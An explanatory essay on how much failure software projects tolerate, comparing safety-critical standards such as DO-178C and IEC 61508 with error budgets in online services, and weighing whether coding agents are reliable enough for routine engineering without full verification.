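# How much error software projects tolerate, and whether current language models are reliable enough for routine software engineering

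## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Software reliability is the degree to which a program does what it should in use. No sizable program is free of mistakes, so the people responsible for one have to decide, by written rule or by habit, how often and how badly it may fail. Large language models (statistical systems trained on very large amounts of text and code that can produce both) now write a good part of the world's new software, and their code contains mistakes too. Whether that code is reliable enough to use without a full check depends on the program it goes into.

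A programmer might write a line of code that multiplies two numbers and rounds the result to one decimal place when it should keep two. Given 3.2 and 0.05, the line would return 0.2 instead of 0.16, with no error message.

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In the pump's software, 3.2 might be a newborn's weight in kilograms and 0.05 the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pump would then deliver a quarter more of the drug than the doctor ordered, which could do serious harm if it is a powerful heart drug. For a 70-kilogram adult, the same line returns 3.5, which is correct, so a test using only that weight would pass.

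Suppose a line of code multiplies 3.2 by 0.05 and returns 0.2 instead of 0.16. In an online shop, where 3.2 is a price in dollars and 0.05 is the sales tax rate, the customer pays 20 cents of tax instead of 16. Ten thousand such sales overcharge customers by $400 before someone notices, corrects the line the same afternoon and refunds the difference. In an analyst's one-off script, the same numbers could represent 5% of 3.2 million customers, and a chart would show 0.2 million instead of 0.16 million. If the analyst only wanted to know whether the group was closer to two hundred thousand people or two million, the wrong figure still gives the right answer.

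So whether a model is "reliable enough" depends on the project. Galois, an American firm that works on high-assurance software, wrote in *Can we digitally engineer expertise for the masses?*, an essay from the early ChatGPT period, that the bar for "good enough" is much lower where many different behaviours would be acceptable and mistakes have minimal consequences. It gives an individual's Python script as an example.

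### Defects, failures and tolerance

A *defect* is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has caused harm. A *failure* is an occasion when running software does not do what it should. The pump's rounding line is a defect from the day someone writes it, but it causes a failure only with certain combinations of patient weight and dose. Some defects never cause a failure and others cause ten thousand in a day, so the number of defects is a poor guide to how a program behaves in use.

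*Severity* is the amount of damage a failure does. The failure in the shop costs four cents, while the one at the pump may kill someone. *Error tolerance* is the rate and severity of failure that a project's owners, users or regulators accept. Both measures are necessary because a shop may accept a hundred missing product pictures a day but not charging one customer's card twice. Some safety standards set the limit as a number of dangerous failures per hour, and many online services work to an agreed allowance of failure, but in small projects nobody writes the tolerance down.

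*Safety-critical software* is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. *Ordinary software* is everything else, including internal scripts, hobbyists' games, bank websites and large commercial services.

All three rounding errors are also *silent failures*. Unlike a crash, a silent failure raises no error, and its wrong output looks correct. An *escaped defect* is a defect that gets past every check and reaches users.

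*Full verification* means checking every change against its complete requirements, either by thorough human review and testing or by mathematical proof. Ordinary testing falls well short of this because it checks only particular inputs. A proof can cover every input at once, but it establishes only its formal statement. AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, describes a recent case in which AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean in about a week. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs that a computer can check. The requirement was that decompressing compressed data should return the original data, and although this sounds simple, the proof ran to 32,000 lines. The theorem that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, presented in May 2026 holds only for inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), a condition that the plain-language requirement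 leaves out.

Few projects have ever worked this way. Galois, a firm that argues for wider use of proof, concedes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that constructing proofs by hand is extremely difficult even for experts and that the cost quickly becomes prohibitive.

### How a change travels from request to release

Most teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. A change to the code starts with a request. For example, a customer complains about the tax on a $3.20 item, and someone at the shop adds the complaint to the team's task list. A programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it in a separate copy of the code, and adds a test that checks the tax calculation against the right answers for known prices. The programmer saves the work as one or more commits, which are recorded steps in the repository's history, then opens a *pull request*, a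 proposed change that colleagues and machines can check before the team merges it into the shared code.

Opening the pull request usually starts automatic checks. A server builds the program, runs the project's tests and often scans the code for known kinds of mistake. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, offers a service for this called GitHub Actions. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the service ran 45.4 billion jobs in the year to September 2026. If the checks pass, a colleague reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it, a step called code review. The change is merged after it is approved.

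Release makes the new version available to users. A website's developers can release a change minutes after merging it, often to a small share of visitors first, and restore the old version if failures rise. A pump maker can't reverse a release as easily, and may face months of further testing and regulatory review before the corrected code reaches patients.

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and submit changes. Earlier tools mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), agents start from a description of the task and can produce a complete pull request. In the shop's case, an agent would take the text of the complaint, search the repository for the tax calculation, change the line, write and run a test, work through any error messages, and open the pull request with a summary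 of the change. Many repositories now contain a configuration file with standing instructions for agents.

In this pattern, the human programmer writes the instruction at the start and judges the result at the end. The programmer may have a lot to judge. According to Rojas, about 87% of the pull requests that agents start on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without detected agent involvement. AI agents can also do the judging. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

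### How much code agents write

In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026). The September total was 110 million, about six times the March number. Rojas explains that the count includes only agents that GitHub could detect, so the true share is probably higher, and that it covers pull requests rather than lines of code. Some of these pull requests are never merged. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that none of these figures measure the quality of the software.

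Developers' own estimates support this. Between May and July 2026 JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written with some AI help and 27% written by hand. These add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from broad bands, so the figures are rough. The answers also varied widely. About 22% of developers had agents write more than four fifths of their code, while those who work mainly in C and C++, common languages for embedded devices such as pumps, still wrote 38% by hand.

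Individual companies report higher numbers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry, because the published figures count different things.

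### The argument

Much of this work consists of *routine tasks*, which are familiar, well-specified engineering tasks such as fixing a small bug, writing a test, updating a dependency (moving to a newer version of someone else's code) or adding a simple feature. The tax correction is a routine task. The argument for letting models do such work without full verification has four premises and a conclusion.

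1. Most software tolerates some rate of failure.
2. On routine tasks, current models err at some measurable rate.
3. The checks that projects already run remove most of those errors.
4. What remains is within the project's tolerance and comparable with what human programmers leave behind.
5. Therefore models are reliable enough for routine work in ordinary software without full verification.

The conclusion does not apply to safety-critical software. Other projects would keep their usual tests and reviews, and would drop only the requirement that someone check each change against everything the software must do.

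A little arithmetic ties the premises together. Suppose a team takes in *N* changes a month, a share *e* of them contains a defect, and the checks catch a share *c* of the defective ones. The number of defective changes that escape each month is then

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If 10 of 100 changes are defective and checks catch 8 of those 10, two defective changes get through. Premise 2 supplies *e* and premise 3 supplies *c*. Premise 4 compares the outcome with the tolerance. To make that comparison, the team also has to know how severe the resulting failures are, which the formula leaves out. The number of defective changes that get through also rises with *N*. If a team uses agents to merge six times as many changes, and *e* and *c* stay the same, twelve defective changes get through a month instead of two.

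Premise 4 makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. A model might leave more defects than a human programmer but still few enough for an internal tool. Or it might match human programmers on a project where their work was never good enough without closer checking.

### Who accepts it and who does not

Some engineers accept the argument and go further than its conclusion. Justin McCarthy of StrongDM, which sells access-control software, writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) that people must not write or review the code. The agents work from specifications and test scenarios instead. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who had seen the team's work, connects this approach with what Dan Shapiro called the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption.

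Others take positions closer to the argument. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the model write roughly 90% of the product's code and holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. The team still reviews code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wonders in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) whether teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems.

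Doubts about premise 2 concern whether anyone knows the error rate well enough to rely on it. *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic* (2026), by the software engineering professor Miroslaw Staron, discusses a test of three models on 212 real changes from eight open-source projects. A model succeeded if its code compiled, passed an automatic scan and passed the project's own tests. Success rates ranged from 0% to 60% across projects, though the models were small or old by late 2026, including GPT-4o from 2024. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of teams will not ship AI-generated code because they say they cannot judge the risk in their own case.

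Critics of premise 3 argue that the checks cannot keep up. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) study 718 firms and find that after firms adopt agents, reviews take longer and a larger share of changes needs revision. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta more than doubled in size within a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) objects that AI is rewriting the world's software and no one is formally verifying the result, which also challenges premise 4.

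Much of the case against premise 4 comes from security testers. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Veracode, which sells security testing, followed more than 100 models for a year and found that their code passed its security tests only 56% of the time, with no improvement in the rate. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (Stanford Law School, 2026), which criticizes StrongDM's method, raises the legal objection that existing law is based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. On that view, a low failure rate would not be enough, because someone must still answer for the failures that occur.

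Others accept the conclusion only for some projects. Addy Osmani, a software engineer and author who is enthusiastic about agents, argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that someone who builds alone and has no users yet faces a different problem from a team that looks after a ten-year-old application. Staron distinguishes between tasks as well as projects, and would use models for small functions and routine algorithms but would not trust them with critical production code.

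## How safety-critical software sets acceptable failure rates

Safety standards limit how often a failure may happen based on the harm it could do. The worst failures get the lowest limits, down to about one in a billion hours of operation. Nobody can run a program long enough to confirm a rate that low, so the standards mostly prescribe how to write and check software. They also have rules for the tools programmers use, and a language model is one of those tools.

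### From severity to a limit

Aviation has the best-known scale of acceptable failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effect and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour. The table adds the matching levels of DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software.

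| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
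| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken film screen | None | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a target of one per ten million hours for all accidents caused by systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each.

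Although the limit came from dividing up a budget, it is still sensible, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it implies about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. The FAA does not accept the number alone as proof of safety. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it gives little weight to a good calculation if experience shows that the event can happen.

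Factories, chemical plants and railways use IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or standards derived from it. It applies to *safety functions*, meaning actions that keep risk acceptable. A guide by IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the machine must switch off the motor and stop the blade within a second. The required reliability depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or cut it off, and on how often people lift the cover.

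A *safety integrity level*, or SIL, sets how reliable a safety function must be, on a scale from 1 to 4. The blade in the guide's example gets SIL 2. The failure limit is per hour for functions that work continuously or frequently, and per demand for functions that rarely have to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Dangerous failures per demand (at most one demand a year) |
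|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The scale deliberately stops at SIL 4. The current edition of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) doesn't allow anyone to claim a rate below one dangerous failure per billion hours for a single system, because the IEC considers that the lowest rate a fairly complex system can achieve at present.

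Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which has its own four levels, ASIL A to D. An engineer rates how badly a failure could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver could control it. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed scores worst on all three and gets ASIL D. Itemis, a maker of engineering software, points out that ASIL and SIL do not convert one to one, partly because ASIL takes the driver's control into account. ISO 26262 sets hourly targets only for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

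IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, sets no acceptable failure rates. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software cannot contribute to an injury, class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and class C software could contribute to serious injury or death. The software in the infusion pump that rounds a newborn's dose would be in class C unless something outside the software reliably prevented the overdose. When choosing a class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail.

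### Why software gets a process instead of a measured rate

A relay or valve wears out, and its maker can run a thousand of them, count the failures, and combine the result with figures for other parts. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains that software does not wear out in this way. A program's defects are there from the first day, and whether it fails depends on the input, as with the rounding line in the pump's code.

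IEC 61508 classes software defects as *systematic* faults, which come from mistakes in specification or design. According to the IEC, the probability of the failures they cause "cannot in general be quantified". By convention, a project that has met all the standard's requirements for a given safety integrity level (SIL) may claim to have achieved that level's failure rate. For software, "SIL 3" therefore mainly describes how strictly the engineers worked rather than a measured failure rate.

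Aviation has a similar arrangement. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". According to the FAA, engineers used to find design errors by testing systems exhaustively. This still works for simple systems, but engineers may be unable even to list all the possible states of a complex one. The FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, a planned programme to prevent and find errors that becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

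The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes how this works for software. DO-178C sets objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence developers must keep. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Many of these objectives concern traceability. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also link each piece of code back to a requirement, because the software should not contain code that no requirement calls for.

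Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two in which a different condition is false while the other stays true.

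Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a defect. One test with a 70-kilogram patient would execute the pump's rounding line, and because that line contains no decision, the test would satisfy even the level A rule for it. DO-178C therefore has developers derive tests from the requirements first, then use coverage to find code that those tests missed. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also carry out many of the checks. The other standards are similar. According to itemis, higher SILs call for stricter methods and more independent reviewers.

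Nobody has shown that following 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Regulators rely on experience instead. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because aircraft designed using them and its rules against single points of failure have been acceptably safe in service.

### How much a clean test record can show

Suppose a program runs *n* times on inputs typical of its real use and never fails. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make the record very unlikely. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

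(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, a program's failure rate is probably no higher than 1%, by what statisticians call the *rule of three*. The rule also applies to hours of operation if the program fails at a constant average rate. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a team needs about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or ten thousand machines about 34 years.

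Those totals apply only if the program never fails during testing. If it fails once, the team needs about 4.7 billion hours instead of three billion. If someone corrects the defect, the team has spent the earlier hours testing a slightly different program, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a defect worse than the one it removes.

Butler and Finelli's NASA paper and Littlewood and Strigini's paper both conclude that testing takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli take a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion of a program, who has watched it run for *t* hours without failing, should expect a 50:50 chance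 that it will last another *t* hours. An even chance of a further billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

One proposed way round this is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers correct defects, then extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one correction to under 0.1% after six. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 defects to reach that level, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

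Real test records also show diminishing returns from testing. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Defects that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the defects each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

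Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the three versions' outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard enough that separate teams get them wrong. For very reliable software, testing couldn't establish independence either, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably look independent after a century of testing.

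The remaining source of evidence is the development method's track record. Suppose a company has used one method on *n* products and all of them were reliable enough. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. This is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and even this estimate is generous because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

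Lower reliability targets are easier to verify. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Where they can, a project that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. At SIL 1, the lowest level on the IEC scale, the upper limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and 100 machines can build up the necessary 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months.

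Systems that rarely have to act are even easier to test. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, gives the upper limit for SIL 4 in such systems as one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands. For an emergency shutdown, 30,000 successful trials would support that rate, provided that engineers can simulate the emergencies quickly and realistically. Engineers can't use this shortcut for a flight-control program, because it makes ten decisions every second.

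### When a tool needs its own approval

Programmers of safety-critical software have long used programs that write or check code. For example, a compiler translates code into machine instructions, and a defect in the compiler can introduce a defect into an aircraft's software. DO-178C and its companion standard DO-330 address this risk through *tool qualification*, which means producing evidence that a tool works correctly.

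According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a team must qualify a tool that it uses to meet a DO-178C objective if nobody verifies the tool's output. If engineers check all of the output by other approved means, the tool doesn't need qualification, and its error rate is limited only by how many errors they are willing to tolerate.

The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what could go wrong. A tool whose output goes into the airborne software could insert a defect, so it faces the strictest requirements, ranging from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) for level A software to TQL-4 for level D. A tool that only checks code can miss a defect but cannot add one, so it normally needs TQL-5, the least strict level. If the team also uses its results to drop or reduce other checks, the tool needs TQL-4 for level A and B software. According to *DO-330/ED-215*,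 a booklet from the compiler maker AdaCore, DO-330 closely resembles DO-178 because its writers adapted it from that software standard. Qualifying a tool at the top level is therefore much like certifying flight software.

If a coding agent writes a level A flight-control function and engineers meet every verification objective without relying on the agent, it needs no qualification. If they skip part of the verification because the agent's code is usually right, they are relying on a tool that can insert defects, and the agent would need TQL-1. If the agent instead reviews a person's code and the team drops another check as a result, it would need TQL-4. Agents already commonly review other agents' code in ordinary software, but an avionics team that relied on such reviews to meet a DO-178C objective would have to qualify the reviewing agent or verify its reviews.

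A general-purpose language model is a poor candidate for TQL-1. Qualification tests a fixed version of a tool against a statement of what it must do, and "write correct code for any request" is hardly a testable requirement. The same request can produce different code on different days, and engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to requirements line by line as they can with a compiler. They would also have to reconsider whether the old evidence still applies after a supplier's update. Checking the output is more practical, though it takes up much of the time the agent saved.

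### Current guidance on model-written code

National committees finished voting on the third edition of the general part of the IEC's standard on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists it as still in development. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. Under draft text from BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard covers AI technology that existing safety methods can handle. If those methods can't fully handle a technology, the standard covers it only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

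Those classes mostly matter for AI that runs inside a safety system. A coding agent fits better under the rules for support tools, which the 2010 edition already applies to compilers and test tools (IEC, 2010). In February 2025, IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the new software part that adds a mandatory annex on how much confidence a project may place in such tools. The annex covers how to classify a tool by how a project uses it, what its past use can show, and what evidence the project must supply. Aviation takes a similar approach, in which the same tool may need a great deal of evidence in one project and none in another.

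Engineers who write about the subject hold similar views. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for SAE International, the automotive and aerospace engineering society, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models by how much the model does on its own, how much its output affects the system, and how easily people can inspect that output. They find substantial benefits, but also "a significant source of development risk" where safeguards are missing. They warn against both trusting the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. In December 2024, when models were much weaker, Robert, Ozkaya and Schmidt wrote in *Transforming Software Engineering and Software Acquisition with Large Language Models* that existing verification methods still apply and that people must review the output carefully in fields such as aerospace and healthcare.

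### Whether it matters who wrote the code

If the checks are complete, it should not matter who wrote the code. The standards are largely consistent with this principle. A DO-178C level depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft, and the objectives are the same for a beginner's code as for an expert's. The principle holds fully for components simple enough to test exhaustively. If a circuit or routine has eight possible inputs and gives the right answer for all eight, it is safe to use regardless of who designed it.

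Complex software never gets checks like that, which is why development assurance exists. Some of the confidence has to come from what people believe about the code before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an engineer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, the engineer essentially has to believe it will meet that target before testing begins. For human teams working to DO-178C, decades of safe flying partly support such a belief. A coding agent has no comparable record, and it is unclear how much of one model's record should apply to its successor.

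An independent reviewer is useful because the reviewer's mistakes differ from the author's. If one model interprets the requirement, writes the dose calculation and then writes its tests, it can repeat one mistake in all three. It might decide that one decimal place is enough and test the calculation only with adult weights. The code would pass its tests, with full coverage and a link to its requirement. A single human programmer could do the same, and in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even people who had worked separately made some of the same mistakes. Having another person or model write the tests should help, but their errors may not be independent of the author's.

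How much it matters who wrote the code therefore depends on the failure rate a project must demonstrate. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, 3,000 clean runs on realistic inputs are enough, whether a person or a model wrote the code. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, no feasible amount of testing is enough, and nearly all of the confidence has to come from who wrote the code and how they worked.

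## How much error ordinary software tolerates

Many large online services set a written limit on how much failure they accept. The best-known method comes from Google, where *site reliability engineers* keep services running. They agree with each product's managers on an acceptable rate of failure, then use it to decide how fast the software may change. Other companies have adopted the method, including GitLab, a code-hosting company. GitLab also includes availability in its contracts with customers, according to its *Engineering Error Budgets*.

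### Error budgets

A *service-level indicator* measures how well a service is working, usually as the number of good events divided by the total. A *service-level objective*, or SLO, is the target for that measure. The *error budget* is the difference between the target and 100%. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

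A team can also count its budget in time. For example, 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days is 43.2 minutes. The figures below come from *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), Google's first book on the subject.

| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days | Failure allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
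| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 25.9 seconds | 5.26 minutes |

Even the strictest of these targets allows some failure every month, whereas the highest safety integrity level allows a system less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 years.

Teams use their error budget mainly to release changes. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how developers can release new versions as long as some budget remains. If it runs out, they stop releasing and work on reliability. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the rules for an imaginary game service. If the service exceeds its budget for the past four weeks, the team halts every change except the most urgent fixes and security fixes. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and correct the root cause. The policy focuses on releases because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's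 outages.

Suppose the online shop receives 3 million requests in four weeks, spread evenly, and has a 99.9% target, which allows 3,000 errors. It handles about 74 requests a minute, so a bad release that breaks every page for ten minutes causes about 744 errors. The shop can have four such releases in four weeks and still meet its target. If the team first sends each release to 5% of visitors, and still notices the problem within ten minutes, a bad release causes only about 37 errors, and the shop can have about 80 of them.

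This matters for teams that use agents to merge many more changes. In the earlier example, a sixfold increase in changes raised the number of escaped defects from two a month to twelve. If each defect broke the whole shop for ten minutes, the twelve would use three times the budget. If releases went to only 5% of visitors at first, they would use about 15% of it. The team can therefore accept more defects without improving its code, if it notices them quickly and can undo them.

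Stopping releases can also cause failures later. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when it ends.

### Why Google rejects a target of 100%

Some parts of a large system will eventually fail at the same time, even if each has a backup. Google estimates that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it, and the benefit can be small. For a service with $1 million in revenue, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% availability would save at most $900 in lost revenue, if every request is worth the same.

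Users may not notice when an already reliable service becomes more reliable. Google has measured typical error rates between 0.01% and 1% for internet providers. Someone whose connection drops one request in 1,000 is unlikely to notice whether an online shop fails on one request in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

The most important objection to a 100% reliability target is that the team could never change anything, because new features, security patches and new hardware all carry some risk of an outage. Google therefore treats a target as a maximum as well as a minimum. If a service greatly exceeds its target, its team could have accepted more risk of outages and released features faster.

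These arguments work best for failures that users can see. A customer whose page fails to load can try again, and may blame the connection. But a silent failure, such as sales tax shown as 20 cents instead of 16, gives the customer no reason to reload the page, and a poor connection wouldn't explain it.

They may not use up any error budget either. In Google's worked example of a mobile game, the availability measure counts every response as a success unless the server returns an error code, so the shop's rounding defect would pass on every sale. Google also describes indicators for correctness. A team can feed in data with known answers, or recalculate a sample of results by a separate method, and count how many match. Someone has to build that check first, and it needs realistic examples, because a test set with no $3.20 item might miss the shop's defect.

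So staying within an error budget shows that a service responds often enough, but not that its answers are right. This distinction is important for model-written code.

### What human programmers leave behind

Premise 4 compares the defects that remain in model-written code with those that human programmers leave. A common measure is *defect density*, the known defects per 1,000 lines of code. Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004), a programming handbook, puts the industry average at about 1 to 25 defects per 1,000 lines of delivered software. It also cites 1992 figures for Microsoft's applications of 10 to 20 defects per 1,000 lines during internal testing and 0.5 in the released product. At these rates for released software, an online shop with 100,000 lines of code would open with 50 to 2,500 defects.

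Automatic scans give lower numbers. Coverity, which made a tool that searches code for known kinds of mistake, reported 0.59 defects per 1,000 lines in open-source projects and 0.72 in commercial ones for 2013. The tool could detect a line that reads beyond the end of a list, but not a sales tax calculation that uses the wrong number of decimal places.

These figures are a poor way to compare projects. A team that tests more thoroughly finds more defects, so its reported density rises even though its code is no worse. Density also depends on the programming language, because the same task takes more lines in some languages than in others. One advantage of the figures is that they predate language models, so people wrote the code, but they also predate many of the checks that teams use now.

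Another baseline is the *change failure rate*, the percentage of a team's changes or releases that degrade the service and then need a remedy, such as an urgent fix or a return to the old version. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, surveys people about their team's rate. In its 2024 survey, the best-performing group reported about 5% and the worst about 40%. Between them, DORA ranked a group with a 20% failure rate above one with 10%, because the first released more often and delivered changes faster.

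The failure rate per release depends on how many changes each release contains. If a team puts ten changes into each release and 20% of its releases fail, about 2.2% of its changes cause a failure, assuming that every change is equally likely to cause one, independently of the others. A team that did work of the same quality but released every change separately would report a failure rate of 2.2% per release.

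DORA's figures also depend on what respondents remember and what they consider a failure. A two-minute problem and a day-long outage each count once, while a silent failure doesn't count until someone finds it. The survey suggests that many teams tolerate failures in roughly 5% to 20% of their releases, and some in far more. It can't show that a model with a 10% error rate on a test is as good as a human team with a 10% change failure rate, because the model's rate usually measures its work before colleagues check it, while the team's rate covers only the failures that remain after checking.

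Both baselines support premise 1, because companies sell and use software they know has defects. This doesn't prove that they accept the right level of defects. Some companies may leave failures unfixed because they don't know about them or because their customers have no alternative.

### What makes an error tolerable

Five things mostly determine whether a project can tolerate an error.

How much error software can tolerate depends most obviously on how severe the error is. Google compares two failures in an app that stores people's contacts. In one, some profile pictures don't load. In the other, the app shows one user's private contacts to someone else. Google would fix the pictures quickly with the app still running, but would consider taking the whole service offline to stop the privacy failure. A complete outage uses up the error budget fastest, but in this case it is better than continuing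 to expose private contacts.

Quick detection limits how often a failure repeats. The shop noticed it was charging the wrong tax after 10,000 sales and refunded $400. If it made 10,000 sales a day and nobody noticed for 100 days, it would owe a million refunds totalling $40,000, and its tax records would be wrong for a whole quarter.

When a change is easy to reverse, the team can restore the old version without first understanding the defect. In *AI code quality* (2026), the programmer Adron Hall suggests that anyone proposing a change should explain how the team will know it is wrong after release and how they will back it out. Hall also describes a change that is harder to undo, in which a program sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again without marking the second request as a repeat. The customer may pay twice. Restoring the old code stops further double charges but doesn't return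 the money.

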